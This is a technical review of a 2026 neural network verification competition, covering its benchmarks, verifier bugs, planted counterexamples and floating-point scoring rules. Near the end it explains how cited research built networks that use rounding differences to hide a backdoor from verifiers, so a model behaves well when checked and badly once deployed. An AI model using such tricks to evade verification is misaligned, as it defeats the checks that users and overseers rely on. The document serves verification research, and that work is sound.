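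The benchmarks support part of this argument. For ml4acopf and LinearizeNN, the language was the obstacle, and the best verifiers did well once the proposers had worked around it. A better language would not have preserved YOLO's backbone or the layers of the vision transformers, because the obstacle there was the amount of computation the proof required. For SafeNLP, a better language could include Sentence-BERT in the specification, but someone would still have to define which sentences mean the same thing.

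### The case for simplifying

A benchmark can't compare tools if none of them can read it. If the YOLO team had submitted the full detector, most or all entrants would probably have scored zero, and nobody would have learned which methods work best on detectors. Developers can use the simplified version to improve their tools, and proposers can enlarge it later. Simplification also lets more teams take part. For example, twelve verifiers had results on LinearizeNN, compared with only two on Smart Turn.

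VGGNet16 makes the problem manageable in another way, by keeping a standard image classifier at full size and reducing the input set. Some instances vary a single pixel, while others vary all of them. MetaRoom, a benchmark on indoor robots, also uses tiny input sets. It tests whether a classifier still recognizes an object after the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of MetaRoom's 100 instances, but these movements are much smaller than those a robot's camera makes.

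Simplifying an application benchmark does no harm as long as people describe the results accurately. For example, a proof on the YOLO benchmark is evidence about methods for verifying detectors, but not about YOLOv2 itself.

### The range of sizes and domains

The 2026 benchmarks cover aircraft, power grids, databases, video streaming, malware, chatbots and control systems, but image classification is the most common application, with nine benchmarks and 1,075 instances in total. Text has only one benchmark, safeNLP, but it has 1,080 instances. Most of the networks consist of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs.

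The networks range from about a hundred parameters to VGGNet16's 138 million, and size does not predict difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 100% | 10% |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 35% |
| ml4acopf | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 98.6% | 58% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 55% |
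| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 83.3% |

The number of inputs is one reason. The artificial networks in TLLVerifyBench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can split each input range into 100 pieces and check the resulting 10,000 boxes. With safeNLP's 30 inputs, the same approach would produce 10⁶⁰ boxes.

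The size of the perturbation matters too, because it determines how many ReLUs stay undecided. A ReLU in the first layer receives a weighted sum z of the inputs. If some inputs can each change by ε, z can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of their weights. Suppose z is 0.5 for the original image and every weight is 0.1. If one input can change by 0.01, z changes by at most 0.001, so it stays positive and the ReLU is stable. If 1,000 inputs can change by 0.01, z can change by up to 1 and may become negative, so the same ReLU in the same network is undecided.

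LSNC-ReLU is hard despite its small size because its properties cover whole regions of a drone's possible states rather than small neighbourhoods. Transformers are also hard to verify, because they multiply computed values together and such products are harder to bound than ReLUs.

Parameter count does limit verification directly through memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard bound propagation needs all the weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. They adapted α,β-CROWN to spread them across several GPUs, using techniques developed for training large models.

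### How far the benchmarks are from language models

The largest open language models have a trillion parameters or more, over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. None of the competition benchmarks with a published description tests a model that generates text. The closest are safeNLP's small classifier, which uses a language model's embeddings, and the vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models.

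*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further than the competition by applying verification to the full GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method aims to prove that the model's top-ranked next token stays the same under every small change to the numbers that represent the text. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

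That result is weaker than a normal proof. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, and 1.5 was too low. A factor of 2 removed the unsound results in all 150 tests on GPT-2, but reduced the share of certified samples from 54 to 40 per cent. Tests on samples cannot guarantee that a factor of 2 is always enough.

Much of this work uses zonotopes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which also applies them to language models, explains the method. A zonotope is a set of the form

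{c + Gβ : every βᵢ lies between −1 and 1},

where c is the centre and each column of the matrix G is a direction in which the values can vary. Several values can share the same βᵢ, so the zonotope keeps track of how they depend on each other. If x is β₁ and y is −β₁, their sum is exactly zero, while separate intervals would give [−2, 2]. Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly. For other layers, the verifier substitutes a linear approximation and adds an interval that covers the error. These errors build up from layer to layer, which makes deep transformers difficult even if they fit in memory.

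Other researchers are looking for tighter enclosures. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) develop one approach in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, two of whom develop NeuralSAT. Its subtitle, "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models", describes the aim of finding a family of shapes suited to enclosing the values inside such models.

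Even with a fast, exact verifier, researchers would have to decide which property to check. safeNLP already shows that small changes to embeddings do not correspond to changes of wording. Checking every possible text is not feasible either, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token passages. Requirements such as "do not give dangerous medical advice" are even harder to check, because nobody has found a way to write them as conditions on a network's outputs.

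## Benchmarks with known answers: SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU

In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou returned "unsat" on every instance of ViT, a benchmark of small vision transformers. No other entrant found a counterexample, so nothing in the results contradicted these answers. According to *SoundnessBench*, they were later found to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

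Agreement among verifiers would not have proved an "unsat" result correct. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all get bounds from the same library, auto_LiRPA, so one bug there can make all three wrongly return "unsat".

Two benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers know the answers in advance. The networks in SoundnessBench are trained to fail at secret points. The networks in SAT ReLU encode logical formulas that are satisfiable or unsatisfiable by construction.

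### How SoundnessBench hides a counterexample

If a verifier's initial attack finds a counterexample, the verifier never runs its proof code. To test that code, a benchmark needs counterexamples that attacks miss.

The designers, some of whom develop α,β-CROWN, made such instances from scratch. For each network, they drew 20 random inputs and gave each input one of two labels at random. Each input has a box of allowed changes around it, with ε equal to 0.2 or 0.5, and no two boxes overlap. They planted a counterexample in ten of the boxes by moving every number in the input up or down by 98 to 100 per cent of ε, which puts the counterexample near a corner of the box. A box in 25 dimensions has about 34 million corners, and one in 75 dimensions has about 4 × 10²².

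The network has to give the wrong label at the ten planted points and the right label everywhere an attack might look. The training loss has one term for each aim:

L = L_cex + L_adv.

L_cex is the average, over the planted points x′, of

max(0, f_y(x′) − f_w(x′) + λ),

where f_y is the score of the correct label, f_w is the score of the chosen wrong label, and λ is 0.01. (The paper's formula uses an undefined symbol for the input to f_y, but its definition of a counterexample requires x′.) If the correct label scores 0.30 and the wrong one 0.25, the loss is 0.06. Once the wrong label leads by 0.01, the loss is zero and training stops pushing. The usual cross-entropy loss would keep widening the lead, which makes the planted point easier for an attack to find. On four test networks, the designers hid an average of 0 to 1.2 counterexamples out of ten with cross-entropy, and 5.8 to 10 with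 the capped loss.

L_adv is a form of adversarial training, which trains a network on the inputs that an attack finds. In each of 5,000 rounds, a PGD attack searches all 20 boxes for inputs that the network misclassifies. The designers trained on the inputs found in the last 300 rounds together, because correcting the network in one place tends to break it in another. When they kept only the inputs from the last one or ten rounds, they could not hide any counterexamples.

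After training, they attacked each network again with a much stronger PGD attack, which used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They discarded every planted counterexample in a box where either attack succeeded. Of the 260 they had planted, 206 remained:

| Architecture | Networks | Counterexamples still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | 4 | 36 of 40 |
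| Two convolutional layers | 4 | 34 of 40 |
| Three convolutional layers | 4 | 36 of 40 |
| Convolution and average pooling | 4 | 20 of 40 |
| Fully connected, "4 hidden" | 2 | 18 of 20 |
| Fully connected, "5 hidden" | 2 | 13 of 20 |
| Convolution with tanh activations | 2 | 18 of 20 |
| Convolution with sigmoid activations | 2 | 11 of 20 |
| Vision transformer | 2 | 20 of 20 |

The regions where the networks fail are tiny. On one average-pooling network with ε = 0.5, changing each coordinate of a planted point by about 0.00026 was enough, on average, to make the network's answer correct.

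The benchmark also includes the 260 inputs without planted counterexamples, because if every instance were "sat", a developer could pass by making the verifier never answer "unsat". Nobody knows the answers to these regular instances, so they help hide the instances with planted counterexamples but can't be used to detect errors.

### The bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou

Any "unsat" result on the 206 instances was a false proof. The designers ran four verifiers on these instances, with a limit of 100 seconds each. They tried α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two ways of splitting, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 versions.

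| Verifier | False proofs | Where |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | Tanh (10), vision transformers (19) |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

Marabou 2024 and PyRAT could not run the vision transformers, so their clean results cover fewer instances.

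The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the auto_LiRPA library. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of each window. With a window of two numbers that moves one place at a time, the row 1, 5, 3, 7 becomes 3, 4, 5. If the window moves two places at a time, the result is 3, 5. The library always computed bounds as if the window moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the bounds were for the wrong layer, and the library gave no warning.

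On ten instances, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both returned a false "unsat", a shared mistake that comparing the two verifiers cannot catch. In a competition, both would have earned full points unless another entrant found a counterexample. The designers sent their test cases to auto_LiRPA's developers, who corrected the library, and both verifiers now use the corrected version.

The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to the quadratic-programming part of Gurobi, the commercial solver it calls. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the tanh networks, but it does not support the vision transformers, so it could not be tested on the larger group of errors.

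### SAT ReLU: logical formulas as networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed SAT ReLU, which the 2025 competition already used. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) explains the encoding.

The formulas use variables that are either true or false. A clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all its clauses true.

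The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and it has one ReLU per clause, which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), the neuron is

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

The clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and the neuron then outputs 1. In the other seven cases the expression in brackets is zero or negative, so the output is 0. The published rule gives each plain variable a weight of −1 and each negated variable a weight of +1, then adds a constant equal to 1 minus the number of negated variables. This clause has one negated variable, so the constant is zero and the rule gives the same neuron.

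The network's first output is

y₁ = 1 − (the sum of all clause neurons).

It equals 1 if every clause is true, and is zero or negative if any clause is false.

That would be enough if the inputs could only be 0 or 1, but a verifier works with whole ranges, here from 0 to 1. Setting every variable to 1/2 makes the expression in brackets −1/2 for any clause of three different variables. All the clause neurons then output 0 and y₁ is 1, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. To rule out such inputs, the network has a second output, y₂, which adds up the following term for every variable x:

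ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

For x between 0 and 1/2, the second ReLU is 0 and the term equals x. For x between 1/2 and 1, the term is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. Its graph is a tent that peaks at x = 1/2 and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Since no term is negative, y₂ is zero only if every variable is 0 or 1. An input meets the specification if y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

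The idea comes from Katz and colleagues' proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but their condition for forcing inputs towards 0 or 1 contains an error. It reads

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

for a small ε. Manino and colleagues point out that every x between 0 and 1 satisfies it. At x = 1/2, for example, both ReLUs are 0. If SAT ReLU had used this condition, some of its supposedly unsatisfiable instances would have had counterexamples. A known answer is only as reliable as the argument behind it.

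### How the designers fix the answers

To make a satisfiable formula, the generator first picks the values of all variables, then adds random clauses that those values satisfy. An unsatisfiable formula starts from a contradiction, "x₁ and not x₁". The generator repeatedly picks a clause and replaces it with two longer ones, one with an extra variable and one with that variable's negation. For example, it can replace (x₁) with (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂). Whatever the value of x₂, one of the two new clauses still requires x₁ to be true, so the contradiction survives. Doing the same to (not x₁) gives a formula of four clauses:

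(x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂).

The competition uses 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, Manino and colleagues' set of 912 test programs for general software verifiers, includes SAT ReLU as C code, along with networks whose answers are known in other ways. For networks with a single input, they ran the code on every 32-bit floating-point number between −2 and 3, about 2.15 billion values. This gives the exact answer, including the effects of rounding, but a network with two such inputs would need more than 10¹⁸ runs. Other networks in the set have outputs that never fall when an input rises, so running the lowest and highest inputs gives their exact range.

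Manino and colleagues used these known answers to measure errors. On average, eight software verifiers were right on 11 per cent of the programs and wrong on 3 per cent, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong.

### Results in 2026

The competition's version of SoundnessBench is a new set of 60 instances on two networks. The entrants found counterexamples to 45 of them and proved 14, which leaves one undecided.

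| Verifier | SoundnessBench: "unsat" (of 14) | SoundnessBench: "sat" (of 45) | Penalties | SAT ReLU: "unsat" (of 50) | SAT ReLU: "sat" (of 50) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 34 | 14 |
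| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Bright | – | – | – | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| ACT | – | – | – | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | – | – | – | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | – | – | – | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| nnenum | – | – | – | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| Agate | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 42 |

A high score on either benchmark is not necessarily strong evidence of soundness. When a verifier finds a counterexample, the result doesn't show whether its proof code would have wrongly verified the instance. The most informative instances are those where a counterexample exists but the verifier fails to find it. On SoundnessBench, CORA had 45 of these and PyRAT had 38, and neither answered "unsat" on any of them. Vibecheck had only six, and α,β-CROWN had none.

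SAT ReLU provides even less evidence of this kind. Ten of the 13 verifiers found counterexamples to at least 49 of the 50 satisfiable instances. n2v and NNV found all 50 but proved nothing, so their lack of errors is little evidence that their proofs are sound.

The planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench are also becoming easier to find. In the original experiments, α,β-CROWN found none on the networks with one or two convolutional layers. In 2026, it found all 45 known counterexamples in the new set, 40 of them in 20 to 29 seconds. The designers recommend retraining the networks against each new attack, because a counterexample that every verifier can find no longer tests soundness.

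The competition scored even these two benchmarks by its usual rule, not by the designers' answers. On five SoundnessBench instances, only α,β-CROWN supplied a valid counterexample, so without its entry a false "unsat" on those five would have earned points. Ladner and colleagues write that the organizers will consider scoring against known answers in future.

### Wrong answers across the whole competition

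Eight of the 13 verifiers received penalties in the 2026 regular track. The count combines wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples:

| Verifier | Penalties | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), malbeware (2), ACAS Xu (1), Cersyve (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
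| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v had none.

Ladner and colleagues list the penalties but not the answers that caused them. Readers can still use the rules to tell some false proofs from faulty counterexamples. A tool can lose points for an "unsat" answer only if someone supplies a valid counterexample, so a penalty on an instance without one must be for a "sat" answer with a faulty counterexample.

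α,β-CROWN's penalty is of this kind. It was on the one undecided SoundnessBench instance, for which nobody had a valid counterexample. The verifier must have answered "sat" and failed to back it up, so this was not a false proof.

Agate's 955 penalties also look much worse than they are, because nearly all of them probably come from the last-minute bug that spoiled its ACAS Xu counterexamples. On safeNLP, 662 instances have counterexamples and Agate received 661 penalties, while all 162 of its "unsat" answers counted as correct. It received no credit for any "sat" answer in the competition. A few of the 955 penalties could still be for false proofs.

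SobolBox, by contrast, received both of its penalties on instances with valid counterexamples, so the most likely explanation is that two of its guessed "unsat" answers were wrong.

The remaining 177 penalties, which went to NeuralSAT, nnenum, SuperSimple, ACT and CORA, could be of either kind. SuperSimple's 14 are all on satisfiable SAT ReLU formulas. Its counterexamples are a more likely source of error than its bounds, because it gets its bounds from the same library as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and neither of them made a mistake on this benchmark. Rounding may also explain some of the 177. Others can investigate further using the verifiers' result files, which the organizers publish.

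### What a clean result can miss

A benchmark can reveal a bug only in code that the verifier runs on it. All the false proofs in the original SoundnessBench experiments involved average pooling, tanh or vision transformers. The competition's version has none of these, so it could not have exposed any of the bugs that the original did. Its networks use fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs and simple reshaping, so that most verifiers can read them. SAT ReLU is even narrower. Its networks have a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so it cannot test how errors in the bounds grow from layer to layer.

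SoundnessBench can also miss mild bugs in code that does run. The paper measures this with deliberately broken versions of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that shrink the input box and the bounds on intermediate layers. The planted counterexamples lie in the outer 2 per cent of the box, so shrinking it by just over 2 per cent removes them from the set that the verifier examines. Yet on the four networks tested, no false proof appeared until everything was shrunk by 26 to 50 per cent. When the verifiers instead skipped subproblems at random, they had to skip 38 to 45 per cent of them before a false proof appeared.

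The likely reason is that the instances are hard to prove even for a slightly unsound verifier, which runs out of time before it can wrongly report that a property holds. Networks that are easier to verify might expose smaller bugs, but hiding a counterexample in them is harder.

The order of the instances can also reveal the answers. In the 2026 results for SAT ReLU, every even-numbered instance is satisfiable and every odd-numbered one is unsatisfiable. A developer who noticed this could answer "unsat" on the odd-numbered instances without proving anything, though a "sat" answer would still need a valid counterexample. There is no sign that anyone exploited the pattern, and shuffling the files would remove it.

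Another check takes less computation, works on any network and needs no planted counterexample. The developer runs ordinary inputs through the network and compares every neuron's value with the bounds the verifier computed for it. A value outside its bounds proves that there is a bug. This check could well have caught the average-pooling error, because the bounds described a different layer. ACT includes such a check, according to Ladner and colleagues. The check cannot detect every error. For example, a verifier that skips a case after a split may still compute correct bounds for the cases it does examine.

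Once a developer has a failing instance, they still have to find the cause. DelBugV, a 2023 tool by Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz, helps by shrinking the network for as long as the verifier still gives a wrong answer.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can pass any number of tests and still return a wrong "unsat" on the next problem. If it also produces a proof that a separate program can check, users can confirm the answer without trusting the verifier or repeating its search.

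The smallest SAT ReLU contradiction, "x and not x", shows what such a proof contains. Its clause neurons are a = ReLU(1 − x) and b = ReLU(x), and y₁ = 1 − a − b. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so a ≥ 1 − x and b ≥ x. Adding these gives a + b ≥ 1, so y₁ is at most 0 and cannot reach 1. The verifier only has to record which inequalities to add, and the checker adds them.

The four-clause formula above needs a split as well. With both variables at 1/2, all four clause neurons output 0, so no argument about y₁ alone can succeed. The proof therefore splits at x₁ = 1/2:

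1. If x₁ is at most 1/2, its term in y₂ is x₁. The specification requires y₂ ≤ 0, which forces x₁ to be 0. The neurons for the first two clauses are then ReLU(1 − x₂) and ReLU(x₂), which add up to at least 1.
2. If x₁ is at least 1/2, its term is 1 − x₁, which forces x₁ to be 1. The neurons for the last two clauses then add up to at least 1 in the same way.

In both cases y₁ is at most 0, so the answer is "unsat". The checker confirms the arithmetic in each branch and makes sure the two branches cover every value of x₁.

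Isac and colleagues' proofs for Marabou have this form. The small overhead they measured on aircraft networks does not carry over to harder problems, because a proof of "unsat" needs an entry for every branch and the number of branches can grow exponentially. A counterexample, by contrast, is a single input. Long proofs are probably unavoidable in some cases, because if every "unsat" result had a short, easily checked proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

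A checked proof still rests on several assumptions. The checker must do its arithmetic correctly, which Marabou's first checker could not guarantee because it used floating-point arithmetic. It must also interpret the network and the specification correctly. A checker that took its definition of average pooling from auto_LiRPA before the correction would have accepted the false proofs, because every step was valid for the wrong layer. A checker with its own definition, written from the ONNX documentation, would have rejected them. A proof about exact real numbers also does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

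The other obstacle is that each verifier needs its own way of producing proofs. *SoundnessBench* gives this as a reason for testing with planted counterexamples, which work on any verifier that can read the files. But more developers are now working on proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite a paper by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer on generating and checking them. Duong and Nguyen develop NeuralSAT. A competition that required proofs could also resolve cases such as ACT's 200 "unsat" answers on ViT.

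## Counterexamples that depend on the hardware, and other limits on reproducing results

Anyone can check a "sat" answer by running the network on the counterexample, and the competition's scoring relies on such checks. In 2025, these checks were unreliable because rounding changed the network's output slightly between machines, so some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organizers had not seen this problem in earlier competitions. The organizers had already presented the 2025 results in July, and Wu did not announce the second set of scores until November.

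### Why two machines can disagree

Most networks compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The machine rounds the result of every operation, so the order of the operations can matter. Between 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and twice that number, the format can represent only even integers. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 + 1.

If the machine computes 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 from left to right, the first addition should give 16,777,217, which the format cannot represent, so the machine rounds it to 16,777,216. The same happens in the second addition, so the result is 16,777,216. If the machine adds the two ones first, it gets the exact answer, 16,777,218.

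A neuron may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor splits such a sum into parts and adds them in parallel, and different chips and software libraries split it differently. The resulting rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can affect whether a counterexample is valid if the output is very close to the limit.

### Two scoreboards for 2025

On the first scoreboard, a counterexample was valid only if it violated the specification exactly when the organizers replayed it. On the second, they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶, or one millionth. These are the results for the regular track:

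| Verifier | Score, zero tolerance | Score, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Wrong answers, zero tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

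The total number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495, but the ranking hardly changed. Only NNV and nnenum swapped places.

A more lenient check produces more errors because a valid counterexample to an instance makes every "unsat" answer to that instance wrong. The number of credited "sat" answers was the same on both scoreboards, and all 433 additional errors were "unsat" answers that had counted as correct under zero tolerance.

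A tolerance can penalize a correct proof, as the two-ReLU network from the first section shows. The network's largest output on [−1, 1] is exactly 1, so no input satisfies y > 1 and the right answer is "unsat". With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, any output above 0.999999 counts as a violation, so x = 1 becomes a valid counterexample. A verifier that submits x = 1 earns 10 points, while one that proves the property loses 150.

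The zero-tolerance scoreboard had the opposite fault, because it could give points for contradictory answers. On the 200 instances of CIFAR-100, it credited NNV with 190 "unsat" answers and α,β-CROWN with 29 "sat" answers. These total 219, so the two verifiers must have received points for opposite answers on at least 19 instances. With the tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties.

### Which scoreboard was closer to the truth

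On two benchmarks, information from the designers supports the scoreboard that uses the tolerance. One is the 2025 version of SoundnessBench, in which all 50 instances were built to have counterexamples. Under zero tolerance, NeuralSAT still received credit for 12 "unsat" answers and CORA for 18, but all 30 counted as errors with the tolerance.

On CIFAR-100, roughly 36 of the 200 instances had known counterexamples. NNV returned "unsat" on all but ten instances, so at least about 26 of its results were wrong. One of NNV's methods, conformal prediction, estimates a network's outputs from samples and gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. Under zero tolerance, NNV had the highest score on CIFAR-100, and α,β-CROWN scored 67.9. With the tolerance, NNV's score fell to 0 and α,β-CROWN's rose to 100, which accounts for most of the change in their total scores.

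PyRAT's two additional errors, both on MetaRoom, are harder to judge. Its developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, as it did in 2025. The two answers could therefore be correct proofs that were counted as errors because of the tolerance, as in the example with y > 1. Counting them as errors lowered PyRAT's MetaRoom score from 100 to 68.7.

Of the 433 additional errors, 382 were SobolBox's guesses on safeNLP. Differences between machines probably do not explain so many. Five other verifiers had each found counterexamples to at least 636 safeNLP instances, yet none of their counterexamples to these 382 instances seems to have passed the exact check. All five are unlikely to have kept finding outputs within a millionth of the limit.

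More likely, the inputs were slightly outside the allowed set. Attacks often end on the edge of the input box, and a 32-bit number cannot always represent that edge exactly. For example, the closest 32-bit number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If the specification requires x ≤ 0.1 and a verifier stores the limit in this format, an input at the stored limit exceeds the true limit by about 1.5 billionths. An exact check rejects this input, but a check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts it.

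### The 2026 rule

For 2026, the organizers stopped applying one tolerance to the whole specification. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the inputs enlarges the set under test, which can turn an "unsat" problem into a "sat" one. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files, and ignore any output that the verifier reported. There are four possible cases:

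| Input | Output in the reference run | Points for "sat" | Makes other verifiers' "unsat" wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Within the limits | Misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ | 10 | No |
| Within the limits | Misses by more than 10⁻⁴ | −150 | No |
| Outside the limits | Any | −150 | No |

In the example with y > 1, submitting x = 1 still earns 10 points, but the verifier that proved the property now keeps its 10 points too.

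Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, and this seems to have happened on the adaptive cruise control benchmark. α,β-CROWN received credit on all 50 instances, with 34 "unsat" and 16 "sat" answers. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 "sat" answers, so each must have contradicted α,β-CROWN at least once. None of the three received a penalty.

The rule protects correct proofs but misses some false ones, because a real counterexample that falls just short in the reference run no longer exposes another verifier's wrong "unsat". The output tolerance is also 100 times larger than in 2025 and is the same for every network. A difference of 10⁻⁴ is negligible if outputs are in the hundreds, but not if they are around 0.001.

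The exact check on inputs may explain why NeuralSAT was penalized on safeNLP in 2026. In 2025, it received credit for 645 counterexamples there and no penalties. In 2026, apparently with the same version of the program, it received credit for 573 counterexamples and 86 penalties. The total of 659 is close to the 662 instances with known counterexamples, which would be consistent with NeuralSAT again finding nearly all of them, but with 86 slightly outside the input limits. The results for nnenum follow the same pattern, with 636 credited counterexamples in 2025, then 579 and 54 penalties in 2026. Ladner and colleagues do not give a cause. If this explanation is right, NeuralSAT lost third place because of how it rounded its counterexamples, not because of false proofs.

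The organizers call the new rule a compromise. The reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so its output can differ from the exact value that many verifiers analyze. Using a single software version makes the check repeatable, but a counterexample very close to the limit might still fail under another version. The organizers run the check on the processor of the machine each team chose, so two teams' counterexamples may not be tested in quite the same way.

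### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Rounding affects proofs as well as counterexamples. Rounding in the verifier's calculations can make a bound slightly too tight, which may lead to a false proof. Even a correct proof usually describes the network as a function on the real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step.

In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to systematically find images that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims, because the verifier had not modelled floating-point errors properly. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploited numerical errors inside a complete verifier. The networks could hide a backdoor, a behaviour that a secret pattern in the input switches on, from the verifier.

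A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This makes the proof valid for exact arithmetic, but not necessarily for the deployed network. Suppose the network contains the sum 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 and the verifier adds the ones first. No rounding is needed, so both of its bounds are 16,777,218. A machine that adds from left to right gets 16,777,216, which is outside these bounds.

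In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues used such effects to attack deployed networks. If a network subtracts 16,777,216 from the sum above, the result is 2 on one machine and 0 on another, and later neurons can use that number to switch a hidden behaviour on or off. The network can then behave well in the verifier's environment but badly in the user's. A network can detect the number format in a similar way, because 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit. Szász and colleagues concluded that no existing verifier was sound for networks as they actually run.

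These backdoors require deliberately chosen weights, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. The backdoors matter most to people who verify networks from untrusted sources. For an honestly trained network, the main risk is a property that holds only by a tiny margin.

In principle, a verifier can guard against this by proving slightly more than the user needs. If rounding can change the output by at most δ on any machine, then a proof that the exact output never exceeds c − δ guarantees that the computed output never exceeds c. The hard part is finding a small enough δ. For a neuron that adds n products wᵢxᵢ in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard worst-case estimate, valid for any order of addition, is

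δ ≈ n × 2⁻²⁴ × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the error bound δ is about 0.0006, six times the competition's output tolerance. Later layers can amplify the error. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

Another approach is to verify the code that will run. An ONNX file does not specify the order of additions, so the order can differ between machines even when the VNN-LIB 2.0 file declares 32-bit numbers. C code specifies the order of operations, but software verifiers still solve few of the C test programs by Manino and colleagues.

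### Machines of similar cost

Even when rounding plays no role, results depend on the computer. The organizers rent machines from Amazon Web Services, and each team chooses one of three that cost about the same:

| Machine | Virtual processor cores | Memory | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

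Equal cost is a reasonable basis for comparison because it lets each team use the hardware that suits its method. But it does not separate the quality of the method from that of the hardware. In 2026, ten of the 13 verifiers ran on the g5 machine. The other three, SuperSimple, nnenum and SobolBox, ran on the m5 and finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

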